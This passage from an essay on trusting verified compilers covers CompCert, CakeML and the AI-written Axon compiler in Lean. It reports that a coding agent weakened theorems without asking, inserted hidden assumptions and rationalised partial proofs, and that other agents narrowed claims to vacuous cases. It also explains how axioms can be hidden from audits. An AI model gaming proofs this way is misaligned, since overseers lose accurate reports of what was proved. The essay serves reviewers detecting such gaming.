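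The error that affected the theorem most was in floating-point comparison. The machine model compared the two numbers' bit patterns as signed integers. This works for positive numbers but reverses the order of negative ones, so in the model -1 was less than -2. The agent had proved Axon's theorem for a machine that compared numbers this way, using an axiom about floating-point comparison. The repair replaced the comparison rule, restated the axiom and changed 24 lines of proof, but the main theorem statements stayed the same.

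This repair changed a rule that the hardware's behavior had already shown to be wrong. In the edit history, it still looks much like fitting the model to the compiler's output, because the rule and the proofs that depend on it changed together.

Rinard also looked for reward hacking, meaning code that passes the known tests without working in general, and found no evidence of it. Five local repairs were enough for Axon to handle new random inputs. This is good evidence that the agent had not fitted the model to the compiler's mistakes on a large scale, because such a model would have kept disagreeing with the processor. It is weaker evidence about rare cases. None of the repairs touched multiply-add, and random tests can easily miss that mismatch because the two results seldom differ unless the product and the number added to it are of similar size.

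### What the proofs leave to be read

According to Rinard, Axon's correctness proofs "eliminated any need to audit or even examine checked or verified code", and he did neither, which saved a great deal of time. The agent once proposed, wrote and tested a new register-allocation heuristic in less than an hour, and it made some programs up to 1.85 times faster. Axon could use the heuristic at once because the checker would discard any faulty result.

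The proofs also caught bugs that tests could easily have missed. For instance, the compiler generated no code for copying a floating-point variable on the stack to one in a register. The proof failed until the agent added the missing case.

Rinard's argument is sound for the verified code. As with CompCert, someone still has to read the theorem statements and the two semantics. Six axioms also have to be read, most of which equate floating-point operations in the language with those of the machine. The parser (about 650 lines) and the printer (about 580) are outside the theorem, so they also have to be read or tested. Together the four components make up about 5 percent of the development, which is little enough for one person to read carefully.

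A reader has to check the machine model against the Arm manual, because checking only that the compiler and the model agree repeats what the kernel has already done. A quick look isn't enough. Rinard had found the model plausible before the random tests revealed two wrong rules in it, one for comparisons and one for shifts by more than 63 places.

When John Levine (2026) announced the Axon paper on the newsgroup comp.compilers, he called the claim that the proofs make testing unnecessary "a wee bit aggressive". Rinard's claim is narrower, since he says tests remain useful for unverified code and for assumptions about the environment, and he gives x18 as an example.

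### Where CompCert's proof stops

CompCert's history suggests that errors are most common in the same place when experts write the compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything a CompCert user has to trust. None of the bugs they describe was in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions.

CompCert's theorem ends at a data structure that represents an assembly program. Some of the program's instructions are pseudo-instructions that don't exist on the processor, such as allocating a stack frame, copying a block of memory or jumping through a table. The semantics treats each of these as a single instruction, and unverified OCaml code later replaces it with real instructions. These pseudo-instructions are less extreme versions of `do c`, and there are good technical reasons for them. CompCert models memory as a set of separate blocks,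 so allocating a stack frame creates a new block. A processor only moves the stack pointer, and CompCert's framework cannot easily express the connection between the two.

The drawback is that the theorem doesn't cover the expansion. The code for copying memory tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same, and on four architectures it could produce incorrect programs without any error message. The printer also had bugs. One, which closely resembles the subtraction example, printed the operands of some fused multiply-add instructions in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX, a version of CompCert for another processor, printed "nand" as "and". Both printing bugs remained because compiled programs seldom contain these instructions.

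Another group of errors was in the semantics itself. For each pseudo-instruction, the semantics lists the registers its expansion may overwrite, and on several architectures the lists were incomplete. Monniaux and Boulmé think no wrong code resulted, because the compiler never kept lasting data in the missing registers. But one of the missing registers holds a function's return address, and a common optimisation leaves that register unsaved in functions that call no others. If someone had added the optimisation for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, CompCert could have generated incorrect code and all the proofs would still have succeeded.

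This semantics was adequate only for the code that the compiler happened to emit, although nobody had fitted it to the compiler on purpose. The real risk in modelling a subset is omitting some of an instruction's effects, which is safe only until the compiler changes, whereas omitting the whole instruction is safe. AI-written compilers can change quickly. Axon's register allocator, for example, had 28 commits in less than three weeks.

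A target semantics can be wrong even when it follows the processor's documentation. The processor that CompCert-KVX targets has a special load instruction that returns 0 if the address is invalid. The semantics originally defined the instruction the same way, and the proofs went through. But CompCert also treats an address just past the end of a block as invalid, and the processor may read ordinary memory there and return its contents. The developers corrected the rule so that the result is "undefined", which allows any value. For a backward statement, the model must allow every behaviour the machine has, and may allow more, because the proof covers only the behaviours that the model allows.

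### Target semantics with independent checks

Monniaux and Boulmé think the most important way to increase trust in CompCert is to check its assembly model against the real platform. They point to Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, whose Armv8 model has been tested with Arm's own validation suite. CompCert's assembly model can't simply be replaced with the Sail one, because it describes the processor more abstractly, and an instruction-set model would not specify operating-system conventions such as the one about x18.

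A compiler can keep its small model and still benefit from a large one. For each instruction in the small model, somebody could prove that the large model takes the same step. For Axon, one candidate for the large model is ARMNexus' *LNSym*, an Armv8 machine-code simulator that is already in Lean and comes with conformance tests. Correctness theorems for whole compilers can also extend to independent target semantics. The theorem for PureCake, a compiler for a Haskell-like language, extends to what Kanabar (2023) calls a "realistic, official machine semantics". By contrast, *evm.asm*, an experimental RISC-V assembler in Lean, carries a warning that its instruction semantics do not comply with the RISC-V specification.

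A WebAssembly semantics is convenient to check because the official standard defines the language with formal rules, which researchers have already translated into proof assistants. A reviewer could compare the Basis agents' WebAssembly semantics with the standard rule by rule. The agents that ported CompCert to Lean started from an existing x86-64 semantics. Wang and colleagues still count that semantics among the things a user must trust, along with the unverified printer taken from CompCert. Any mistake in the original semantics or printer is likely to be in the port too.

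The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain, has an unusually thorough set of official tests. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) uses an EVM semantics in Lean called Jaune. Jaune passes all 34,205 official test cases that involve only the versions of the rules in force since May 2025. Baek also derived a formula for the gas (fee units) that one kind of withdrawal uses, and it matched all 3,748 comparable transactions in a stretch of 30,000 blocks. Both results compare the model with something outside the project, so who wrote the model matters less.

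AI agents wrote Baek's proofs, which are about programs already running on Ethereum. Most of these programs came from ordinary unverified compilers. Because they were already compiled, nobody could adjust the compiler and the semantics to fit each other. Proofs about compiled code also catch compiler bugs that a proof about source code would miss. In 2023, attackers drained several pools of the Curve exchange because the compiler had given each protected function its own lock, although the source code specified one shared lock.

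*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) takes a similar approach with another executable EVM semantics. In that work, agents proved that the compiled code of 35 contracts in real use conforms to high-level specifications, regardless of which compiler produced it. Passing the official tests is evidence only for the version of a semantics that was tested, so a project that modifies its copy, as the Solidus compiler project did with its EVM semantics, needs to run the tests again.

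## What do added hypotheses and axioms take away from the theorem?

A theorem covers only the programs that meet its hypotheses, however faithful its semantics are. Each added hypothesis can exclude more programs, and it usually makes the proof easier, so adding one is an obvious option for an agent stuck on a proof. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) reports that Claude Code did this while writing Axon. When a proof became difficult, and almost never otherwise, the agent often tried to settle for part of the goal. It weakened the theorem's conclusion without asking, inserted assumptions into the statement, or left holes in the proof, and it gave a rationale for accepting the partial result. The agent also tended to avoid edits that would spread through the code base, although it handled them well when Rinard pushed it.

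An inserted assumption is harder to find than a hole in a proof. Lean reports holes, but after an assumption is inserted, the proof is complete, the project builds cleanly and the theorem keeps its old name.

The constructed examples below all start from CompCert's form of the theorem. `C refines S` abbreviates "for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B", and a safe program is one that cannot go wrong:

```
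for all S and C:
  if  Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  S is safe  then  C refines S
```

The rejecting compiler already satisfies this theorem, with or without further hypotheses. Those hypotheses matter if they also allow the halting compiler, the looping compiler or some subtler wrong compiler to satisfy it.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

Suppose the proof uses a map `addr` that gives the position at which each command's code begins, and the theorem makes two assumptions about it:

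```
for all S, C and addr:
  if    Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  S is safe
  and   for all c and d,  addr(c) = addr(d)  implies  c = d
  and   for all c and d,  addr(c ; d) = addr(c)
  then  C refines S
```

The proof uses the first assumption to identify the running command from the machine's position. The second is reasonable because the code for a sequence begins with the code for its first command. But together they imply that `c ; d` is the same command as `c`, which is impossible because a command can't be a proper part of itself. No map meets both assumptions, so the theorem is true of every compiler, including the halting and looping compilers.

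No published AI compiler project seems to report such a case, but *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a good example from mathematics. The theorem is about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function of complex numbers that comes up in optics. The handbook the agents were translating lists the zeros with positive real and imaginary parts in order of distance from 0. The Lean version assumed that a sequence contains all of these zeros and that their real parts keep increasing.

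Distant zeros lie close to the real axis, and the function's mirror symmetry pairs each of them with a zero close to the imaginary axis. Whichever zero a sequence starts with, another therefore has a smaller real part, so no sequence can meet both assumptions. The proof compiled without error, and every language-model judge in the comparison accepted the statement as a faithful translation. Their mistake is understandable, because spotting the contradiction takes some knowledge of where the zeros are.

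### A condition that few programs meet

Most compiler theorems have a well-formedness condition, and many need one. Suppose the machine's stack has room for 64 numbers. The theorem then needs a limit on `depth(S)`, the largest number of stack entries that any expression in `S` requires. An agent might start with the simplest case and never return to it:

```
for all S and C:
  if    Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  S is safe  and  depth(S) ≤ 1
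  then  C refines S
```

A subtraction or division needs two stack entries, so this version covers only programs without arithmetic. These include `print 1`, which is enough to exclude the halting and looping compilers, but a compiler that replaces every subtraction and division with `push 99` passes. With `<` instead of `≤`, every compiler passes, because every assignment, print and loop puts at least one number on the stack and so no program qualifies.

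A condition can also exclude the difficult part of a language without mentioning it. If the theorem assumes that every loop's test is 0 whenever execution reaches it, the theorem still covers programs with loops, but only those whose loop bodies never run, so a compiler that deletes all loops satisfies it.

Agents do add hypotheses that narrow the theorem in proofs about single programs. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents short programs and a definition of the programming language, and asked them to write a claim about what each program computes and prove it. In some tasks the definition changed the meaning of familiar symbols. For example, a minus sign could mean addition. In 31 of the 124 attempts at those tasks, the agent's claim left out inputs the task required. Some agents restricted the input so that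 the program's loop never ran.

Written procedures that covered vacuous claims, among other things, reduced the number from 31 to 26. In a later experiment, the model GPT-5.6 Luna proved its claim about the loop `add-loop` for all inputs when it had the procedures, but only for `N ≤ 0` when it didn't. On another program, `count-even`, only the agent with the procedures restricted its claim to `N ≤ 0`. Advice alone is therefore a weak safeguard. The experiment's graders caught the restricted claims with a separate list of concrete inputs that every claim had to cover.

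### Assuming the hard part

Suppose the compiler has two passes. `Flatten` replaces loops with jumps and returns an intermediate program `M`, and `Emit` turns `M` into stack-machine code. The proof for `Emit` is routine, but the one for `Flatten` gets stuck. The following theorem avoids the difficulty:

```
for all S, M and C:
  if    Flatten(S) = M  and  Emit(M) = OK(C)  and  S is safe
  and   M refines S
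  then  C refines S
```

The last hypothesis, `M refines S`, is that `Flatten` is correct on the program `S`. The theorem isn't empty, because its proof still requires `Emit` to be correct. A halting compiler that discards the program in `Emit` fails. If `Flatten` discards the program instead, `M refines S` is false for `print 1`, and the theorem requires nothing of the compiler for that program. The halting and looping compilers both pass if they discard the program in `Flatten`.

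The hypothesis is easy to see when written like this, but much harder to recognise under a name such as `LoweringInvariant S M`, or as eight separate facts about jump targets that together amount to the same thing. A reader can ask how a user would establish the hypothesis for a new program. Here, the user would have to do the missing compiler proof for that program.

### Hypotheses that the theorem doesn't display

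In Lean, a structure bundles several pieces of data, and some of those pieces can be proofs. This theorem appears to cover every program:

```
structure Program where
  body  : Cmd
  quiet : NoPrint body

theorem correct (S : Program) (C : Code)
    (h : comp S.body = .ok C) (safe : Safe S.body) :
    Refines C S.body
```

A `Program` is a command together with a proof that it contains no `print`, so the theorem allows a compiler that deletes every `print`. It still excludes a compiler whose output always halts, which fails on `while 1 do x := 1`, and one whose output always loops, which fails on `x := 1`.

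Type classes can hide a hypothesis in a similar way. A theorem may take an argument in square brackets, such as `[Fits S]`, and Lean automatically searches for a suitable instance when someone uses the theorem. Readers get used to skipping these brackets because most hold technical facts, such as that a type has an addition. If `Fits S` contains the condition `depth(S) < 1`, the theorem covers nothing.

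Section variables are hypotheses that an author declares once, at the top of a section of a file, to avoid repeating them. When a section in Rocq ends, each of its hypotheses becomes a premise of every theorem whose proof used it. Lean's `include` command adds a declared hypothesis to every later theorem in the section. In both systems, the hypothesis may be declared hundreds of lines above the theorem that depends on it.

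Lean's `#check` command prints a theorem's full statement, including its section variables and the terms in brackets. It doesn't print the definitions of `Program` or `Fits`, so a reader has to look those up as well. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends investigating type classes and custom notation in particular if there is any doubt about what a theorem means.

### Axioms

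An axiom acts as a hypothesis of every theorem whose proof uses it, but it appears in none of their statements. Lean's *Axioms* describes axioms as "postulated constants" and requires only that each one have a type. The correctness of `Flatten` can therefore be an axiom too:

```
axiom flatten_ok :
  for all S and M:
    if  Flatten(S) = M  and  S is safe  then  M refines S

theorem correct :
  for all S and C:
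    if  Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  S is safe  then  C refines S
```

The theorem `correct` now has exactly the same statement as CompCert's. If `Flatten` is right, the theorem is true and only lacks a proof. If `Flatten` is wrong about even one safe program, the axiom is false and contradicts the definitions of `Flatten` and the semantics. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of `correct` whatever `Emit` does, and the halting and looping compilers would both pass. If `M refines S` were a hypothesis instead, it would fail for that program, but the theorem would still hold for the others.

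A typing error can make an axiom false. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a constant `size`, whose value the compiler's external code will supply later, and an axiom that `size` is a natural number below 10. If somebody types 0 instead of 10, the axiom implies that there is a natural number below 0, and every statement becomes provable. Axioms that are harmless individually can also contradict each other, as the two assumptions about `addr` would if someone postulated them for a fixed map.

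As a safeguard, Monniaux and Boulmé recommend first proving that something of the postulated kind exists. For `size`, 0 suffices because it is below 10. For `flatten_ok`, the only way to do this is to prove the statement itself, which makes the axiom unnecessary.

Even a consistent axiom can be false of the code that runs. If the external code sets `size` to 11, Rocq cannot detect this, and the compiled program can reach cases that the proof ruled out. CompCert uses axioms to name external functions such as its register allocator, but none of these axioms describe how the functions behave. CompCert checks the allocator's result rather than assuming it is correct.

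One of the 17 axioms in the Basis agents' JavaScript compiler asserts that lowered code, meaning code translated into a lower-level language, corresponds to its source. This should have been a theorem, because the lowering function and the semantics on both sides are defined in the same Lean development, and the correspondence ought to follow from those definitions. If it doesn't, either the compiler or one of the definitions needs repair, and assuming the correspondence as an axiom makes it impossible to tell which. The correspondence is also what a user of a verified compiler most wants to know.

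The development has 14 proof holes and 17 axioms, for a total of 31 unproved items. Counting only the holes, about one in 6,700 lines, makes it look almost finished. An agent can lower that count without proving anything by replacing a "sorry" with an appeal to a new axiom. Some of the axioms may be harmless, but even the total is a poor measure of the work that remains, because a single item can be the correctness of a whole translation.

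### Hypotheses that belong

Removing hypotheses can also go wrong, as it did when the floating-point theorem lost two assumptions in the port of CompCert to Lean. A floating-point format has a precision `prec`, the number of binary digits it keeps, and a limit `emax` on the size of its exponents. The theorem says that if a number is in the format's standard representation and is smaller than `2^emax`, it passes the format's range test. The original assumed `0 < prec` and `prec < emax`. The agents had declared both as instances at the top of a section, and Lean dropped them from the statement.

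Wang and colleagues report that the agents' counterexample to the shortened theorem has precision 2, `emax` 1, mantissa 1 and exponent 0. Its value, 1 × 2⁰ = 1, is smaller than 2¹ = 2, but it fails the range test because its exponent is greater than `emax - prec`, which is -1. The original theorem excludes this format because it requires the precision to be less than `emax`. The agents restored both assumptions, this time stating them explicitly in the theorem, and then proved it from a closely related one.

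The user loses nothing by these assumptions. Both are easy to check for C's usual `double` type, which has `prec` 53 and `emax` 1024.

Such hypotheses differ from harmful ones by meeting two requirements. First, either the compiler checks the hypothesis, or somebody can prove it for the programs that users care about. Second, nobody added it merely to avoid a proof. `depth(S) ≤ 64` meets the first requirement if the compiler calculates the depth and rejects programs that exceed the limit. `depth(S) ≤ 1` could formally meet it too, but would exclude the countdown and almost every other program that anyone wants to compile.

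Axon's well-formedness condition is a legitimate hypothesis. A program must pass the type checker, declare no variable twice, use no reserved names, and contain no `goto`. The compiler checks all of this first, so a user who gets compiled code knows that the program met the condition.

A check in the compiler can replace even a hypothesis as strong as `M refines S`. Axon's theorem does not assume that its optimisations are correct, because the verified certificate checker establishes the correctness of each optimisation it accepts. Rinard found that when the agent was stuck on a difficult or false theorem, the best solution was often to add a check elsewhere in the compiler that made the theorem easy to prove.

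One of these checks is that different register names refer to different machine registers. Axon's intermediate language names integer and boolean registers separately, but two names could refer to the same machine register, so writing to one could change the other. The proof required that this never happen. An agent could have finished the proof by assuming that no two names share a register, but Axon's certificate checker now tests this for each program.

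The second requirement concerns a hypothesis's history, which its text doesn't show. Wang and colleagues made it a rule for their agents that a counterexample could justify reopening an accepted statement for review, but a stalled proof search alone could not. This rule also suits compilers written from scratch. An agent that wants to add a hypothesis can be asked for a program on which the theorem fails without it. For `depth(S) ≤ 64`, any program that overflows the stack is enough. For `depth(S) ≤ 1`, the agent would need a program of depth 2 to 64 that the compiler gets wrong, and such a program would reveal a bug to fix.

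Legitimate axioms are rarer. Lean's three standard axioms extend its logic and have nothing to do with compilers. Axon's six axioms and seven opaque declarations, which are constants whose definitions proofs can't use, all concern floating-point arithmetic. One axiom, for example, is that addition gives the same result in either order. Facts about a processor's arithmetic are at least reasonable to postulate, because no proof in Lean can establish what a chip does. They still need testing, since the axiom about comparisons accompanied a machine rule that was wrong for negative numbers.

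### Finding hypotheses that don't belong

The most useful check is to apply the theorem to a particular program. For the countdown, assuming the stack has room for 64 numbers, this could look as follows:

```
example : Refines countdownCode countdown :=
  correct countdown countdownCode compiles isSafe fitsStack
```

`compiles`, `isSafe` and `fitsStack` are proofs that the countdown meets the three hypotheses. Lean accepts the line only if every hypothesis has a proof, including any that come from brackets, section variables or fields of a structure. Nobody could write the example with the `Program` structure above, because the countdown prints, so the field `quiet` has no proof. If the hypotheses contradict each other, at least one of the proofs is impossible.

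As with inhabited relations, somebody other than the agent should choose the programs, because an easy one such as `print 1` meets even the condition `depth(S) ≤ 1`. The programs should use every construct of the language. The check can still miss a problem with the hypothesis `M refines S`, which can usually be proved for a short program like the countdown by working through its run, even if `Flatten` is wrong about other programs.

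If the compiler can compute a hypothesis, it is easy to measure what share of a test suite satisfies it. For `depth(S) ≤ 1`, the share would be close to zero in any realistic suite. Safety is harder to measure because no algorithm decides it for every program. But the small language takes no input, so running each test program in an interpreter settles most cases. A hypothesis that nobody can think of a way to compute deserves a closer look, since it may be a restated proof obligation.

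The test programs should come from outside the project. All 24 Livermore benchmarks, a well-known set of numerical loops in Fortran, run correctly in Axon, so all 24 meet its well-formedness condition. But the agent first translated them into Axon's language, which has no procedures and only one-dimensional arrays. The result is therefore evidence about programs that an agent has adapted to the compiler, not about Fortran programs as people wrote them. Evidence about adapted programs may be all Rinard needs, since he expects agents to write most code.

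Another check uses the proof to look for contradictory hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, a proposition with no known properties in Lean, and leaves the hypotheses and proof unchanged. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, probably because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. The theorem about Fresnel zeros prompted this check. The judges had accepted its statement, and a later review of its proof found the contradiction. The new check was the only automatic method in the comparison that detected it.

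On 617 statements from six research-level mathematics projects, this check and a simpler one for trivial proofs together raised 12 alarms, few enough for a person to review. Experts found real defects in four of the flagged statements and considered the other eight alarms false.

The check requires a finished proof, and it works only if that proof uses the contradiction. In the `addr` example, an agent might prove the theorem by an ordinary simulation that uses each assumption separately and never combines them. That proof depends on the original conclusion, so it would not compile with `VacQ` as the conclusion, and the vacuous theorem would pass the check. Asking a separate agent to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone catches some of these cases. Neither method detects a condition that is consistent but too narrow, such as `depth(S) ≤ 1`.

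Checking for axioms requires a different tool, Lean's command `#print axioms correct`, which lists every axiom that the proof of `correct` uses, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference advises users to check that the list contains only the three built-in axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof or a theorem it uses has a hole. The editor's check marks ignore holes in other theorems, so the list is worth checking even when the editor shows a theorem as proved. Any other name belongs to an axiom that somebody added, or to a computation that Lean ran as compiled code without having the kernel check it. In Rocq, `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on, according to Rocq's *Vernacular commands*.

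It makes sense to run the command on the worked examples too, since a false axiom makes it possible to prove that the countdown meets any hypothesis.

A clean list is good evidence about axioms. Wang and colleagues audited 75,348 declarations and found none beyond Lean's three. But their main theorem also takes the compiler's interface parameters and certain required certificates as given, and these don't appear in such an audit, because they are part of the statement. Neither command reports ordinary hypotheses. A proof that P implies Q needs no axiom, even if P is false or nobody can establish it. An agent with instructions to remove all project-specific axioms can therefore move an axiom into the statement:

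```
theorem correct  : CompilerCorrect
  -- the proof uses the axiom flatten_ok, and the list shows it

theorem correct' (h : FlattenCorrect) : CompilerCorrect
  -- the list shows no added axiom
```

The agent has proved nothing new, but the list is now clean. Applying `correct'` to the countdown exposes the change, because Lean then requires a proof of `FlattenCorrect`.

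## What if the compiler may reject a program, or its output may stop early?

A theorem without added hypotheses or axioms still has the premise `Comp(S) = OK(C)`, and whoever writes the compiler decides which programs satisfy it. If an agent can't finish the proof for division, it could make the compiler return an error for every program that contains `/`. The proof would then have no case for division, but the theorem's wording wouldn't change and Lean would list no new axioms. This example is hypothetical, and Rinard mentions nothing like it when he describes how his agent settled for part of a goal. But the edit would be easy, and CompCert's theorem would permit it.

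### Why the theorem begins with "if compilation succeeds"

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* says that a compiler may return an error because the program is incorrect, for example because it has a type error, or because the program exceeds the compiler's capacities. In both cases there is no compiled program for a theorem to describe. The premise that compilation succeeds also makes a chain of passes easy to verify, because if each pass either preserves the program's meaning or reports an error, so does the whole chain.

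The rejecting compiler satisfies any theorem of this form, and Leroy relies on testing to rule out such compilers. He can accept this because his concern is that the compiler never silently produces wrong code, and a rejection is visible. The user gets an error message and has no code to run. Tests are also much better at measuring acceptance than at establishing correctness, because a single attempt shows whether the compiler accepts a given program, but the compiled code can run correctly on one input and still be wrong on others.

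### Checking each compilation afterwards

Allowing the compiler to reject programs also permits translation validation, a kind of proof that takes less work than proving that a pass is always right. Unverified code performs the pass, and a verified checker examines each result.

CompCert's register allocator is an example. For each variable, it has to choose a processor register or a place on the stack, and two variables that are in use at the same time must not share one. Finding a good assignment is hard, but checking one is easy. Unverified code therefore finds the assignment, and a few verified functions check it. If the check fails, the compilation stops with an error. In general, given a compiler `Comp` and a checker `Validate`, the following compiler is verified even if nobody has proved anything about `Comp`:

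```
Comp′(S):
  if  Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  Validate(S, C) = true
  then return OK(C)
  else return an error
```

This needs only a proof that `C` preserves the meaning of `S` whenever `Validate(S, C)` is true. The last line is essential because `Comp′` has no code it can safely return when the check fails.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether one preserves the other's meaning, so a validator that never accepts wrong code must reject some correct code. The theorem about `Validate` doesn't limit how much correct code it may reject. A validator that always returns "false" satisfies the theorem and makes `Comp′` the rejecting compiler.

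A milder version of this happened in Axon, whose optimisations each come with a certificate for a verified checker. One optimisation moves constant assignments out of loops. An early version wrongly assumed that a variable assigned a constant inside a loop has that value throughout the loop. The checker rejected the result when a loop assigned several constants to the same variable and accepted it otherwise, so Axon could safely use the faulty optimisation wherever its result was correct. Later, the checker rejected the agent's correct certificates for this optimisation because it could handle comparisons only with a variable on the left, and some comparisons had a constant there. The agent had to generalise the checker and then its proofs.

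Checking also takes time and code. Axon's checker has about 1,000 lines and its proof over 4,500, while all the optimisations together have about 1,350. Checking accounts for roughly 90 percent or more of the time spent on the simpler optimisations, but less than 2 percent for register allocation, the most complex one. The slowest of the 24 benchmarks took 103 seconds to compile with optimisations and about one second without.

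### Axon's totality theorem

To exclude the rejecting compiler, a project can prove that the compiler accepts certain programs. Axon has such a theorem, which Rinard calls the totality theorem. With `WF(S)` for "S is well formed", it has this form:

```
for all S:
  if  WF(S)  then there is a C with  Comp(S) = OK(C)
```

Rinard points out that without the totality theorem, a compiler driver that rejected every program would satisfy his other theorems. The totality theorem is useful only alongside the correctness theorem, since the halting compiler accepts every program and so satisfies totality. Leroy also calls his compiler a total function, but he means only that it always returns a result, which may be an error.

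The theorem covers only programs that satisfy `WF`, so a predicate as restrictive as `depth(S) ≤ 1` would make it nearly worthless. A circular definition can also make the theorem look stronger than it is. If an agent defines `WF(S)` as "every pass succeeds on S", the theorem is true of any compiler, including the rejecting one. A programmer should therefore be able to tell from its source alone whether a program is well formed, without knowing how the compiler works. Axon's conditions, such as correct types and no `goto`, meet this requirement.

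At first sight, totality is incompatible with translation validation, since a checker that may reject correct code could reject a well-formed program. Axon avoids the conflict by treating a failed check differently from CompCert's register allocator:

```
CompCert:  if the check fails, return an error
Axon:      if the check fails, keep the program as it was before
```

Axon can do this because the program before an optimisation is in the same intermediate language as the program after it, and is already known to be correct. A pass that translates from one language to another can't fall back on its input, so Rinard had the agent fully verify the two passes that take a program from source to assembly. He considered certificates for those passes too, but a checker there could reject a compilation step, which he says would have made a meaningful totality property "effectively unprovable".

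Totality also limits the otherwise good habit of adding a check to the compiler when a proof gets stuck. An extra check in the certificate checker can make the compiler drop an optimisation. An extra check in the pass that flattens the source program could make it reject the whole program, so the totality proof fails unless the agent shows that every well-formed program passes the check.

Axon's arrangement loses some of the visibility that Leroy relied on, because discarding an optimisation still produces correct code, only slower. If the checker rejected every certificate, all of Axon's theorems would still hold, but the benchmarks would run more than five times slower on average. This is a far smaller problem than wrong code, but only a performance test would reveal it.

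The totality theorem also doesn't guarantee that the running compiler finishes. The agent wrote the optimisation passes as `partial def`, so there is no Lean proof that they finish. The theorem covers anything such a pass might return. If a pass ran forever on some program, the compiler would produce no code for it, and the theorem would still be true.

### Stopping for lack of memory

A compiler that accepts every program can still be useless if its correctness theorem allows compiled programs to stop early. The best-known theorem that allows this is the one for CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional language in the ML family. CakeML is careful human work, and its developers discuss this weakness openly.

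CakeML has the clause because its source language sets no limit on the size of integers, lists or arrays, while a machine's memory is finite. The small language has the same problem:

```
x := 1; while 1 do (print x; x := x - (0 - x))
```

This program doubles `x` in every round and prints 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever. No machine with finite memory can do that, so a compiler for a real machine would have to reject the program to satisfy a theorem that required all of this output.

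Gómez-Londoño, Åman Pohjola and colleagues (2020), in *Do You Have Space for Dessert?*, give CakeML's theorem in roughly the following form. (The version here omits the compiler's settings and the model of the outside world.)

```
machine_sem (compile prog)  ⊆  extend_with_resource_limit (source_sem prog)
```

Both sides are sets of behaviours, and the theorem requires every behaviour of the compiled program to be in the set on the right. That set contains the source program's own behaviours. It also contains every run that produces some initial part of the source program's output, possibly all or none of it, and then terminates with the result `Resource_limit_hit`. For the countdown, the theorem therefore allows the correct behaviour and four others, which terminate with this result after printing nothing, after 2, after 2 and 3, or after 2, 3 and 6.

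The definition doesn't require the memory to be full. Suppose the stack machine has an instruction `quit` that ends the run with `Resource_limit_hit`. A compiler that turns every program into a single `quit` satisfies the theorem, because empty output is an initial part of any output. It also satisfies a totality theorem, because it never rejects a program. The halting and looping compilers still fail on `print 1`, so the test with the three wrong compilers would not reveal the problem.

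Code from the real CakeML compiler stops early in only four situations: new data doesn't fit in memory even after garbage collection, the stack is full, an object is too long for its length field, or the program uses an operation that the processor lacks. Just two of the compiler's more than 40 passes insert code for these exits. The theorem doesn't guarantee any of this, so someone has to read the compiler or run its output to know it. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls the exemption an "irritating get-out clause" and a "wart".

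The clause also limits what users can conclude about their own programs. Suppose somebody has proved that a source program prints "y" forever. CakeML's theorem then guarantees that the compiled program prints nothing except "y", but not that it prints "y" even once.

Axon's theorem has no such clause and doesn't need one, because each program has a fixed set of variables and arrays, and every number is 64 bits wide. Axon's compiled code may end with an error for division by zero or for an out-of-bounds array access only if the source program can end with the same error. A compiler whose output always reported a division by zero would therefore not satisfy the theorem, since `print 1` cannot end with that error.

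### Proving that the memory is enough

The remedy of Gómez-Londoño and colleagues is a second theorem for programs that provably have enough memory:

```
is_safe_for_space prog  ⇒  machine_sem (compile prog) = source_sem prog
```

The compiled program must now have exactly the source program's behaviour. The `quit` compiler fails this theorem if at least one program meets the hypothesis.

To define the hypothesis, they extended the semantics of DataLang, one of CakeML's intermediate languages, to track memory. At each allocation, the semantics adds up all the data the program can still reach, adds the amount requested and compares the total with a limit. At each function call it does the same for the stack. A program is safe for space if it never exceeds either limit, however long it runs. They proved that whenever the compiled code would stop early, the DataLang semantics predicts it. This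 required updating some 35,000 lines of existing definitions and proofs. The work also exposed mistakes in early drafts of the memory accounting. One draft assumed that a function that ends by calling another needs no extra stack, which is wrong if the other function needs more stack than the first.

They count memory in DataLang, an intermediate language, because earlier optimisations change how much a program uses. For example, a simple function for reversing a list appears to need more stack for longer lists. CakeML turns it into a loop before the program reaches DataLang, and they proved that it needs only a constant amount of stack.

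They proved complete bounds for four small programs, in machine words:

| Program | What it does | Stack | Heap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `yes` | prints "y" forever | 56 | 89 |
| `all` | checks whether five truth values are all true | 56 | 78 |
| `sum` | adds five integers | 56 | 108 |
| `lcg` | prints pseudorandom numbers forever | 182 | 199 |

For `yes`, combining the bound with a proof about the source program gives a theorem that the x86-64 machine code prints "y" forever, given 56 words of stack and 89 words of heap (a little over a kilobyte in total). The new theorem also isn't vacuous, because its hypothesis holds for these examples, which are real programs that produce output.

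Each of the four programs is at most about 20 lines long, but each proof took 8 to 12 person-days, and the proof scripts often had 1,000 lines or more. CakeML compiles whole programs at once, so in general a bound for one module can't be reused in another program. *A flat reachability-based measure for CakeML's cost semantics* (Gómez Londoño and Myreen, 2021) proposes a different way of measuring the heap that should make such proofs much simpler. Coding agents may also reduce the effort, since much of the work is repetitive step-by-step evaluation.

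Some limits can be calculated in advance, which leaves the user less to prove. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* describes a compiler that reuses the lower parts of CakeML to compile a low-level language. Its developers have proved that a stack bound is enough to keep the program from running out of stack.

A new project could exclude the `quit` compiler with much less effort than CakeML's space semantics required, by proving something like this for the small language:

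```
for all S, C and every finite list of outputs l:
  if    Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  S terminates after printing l
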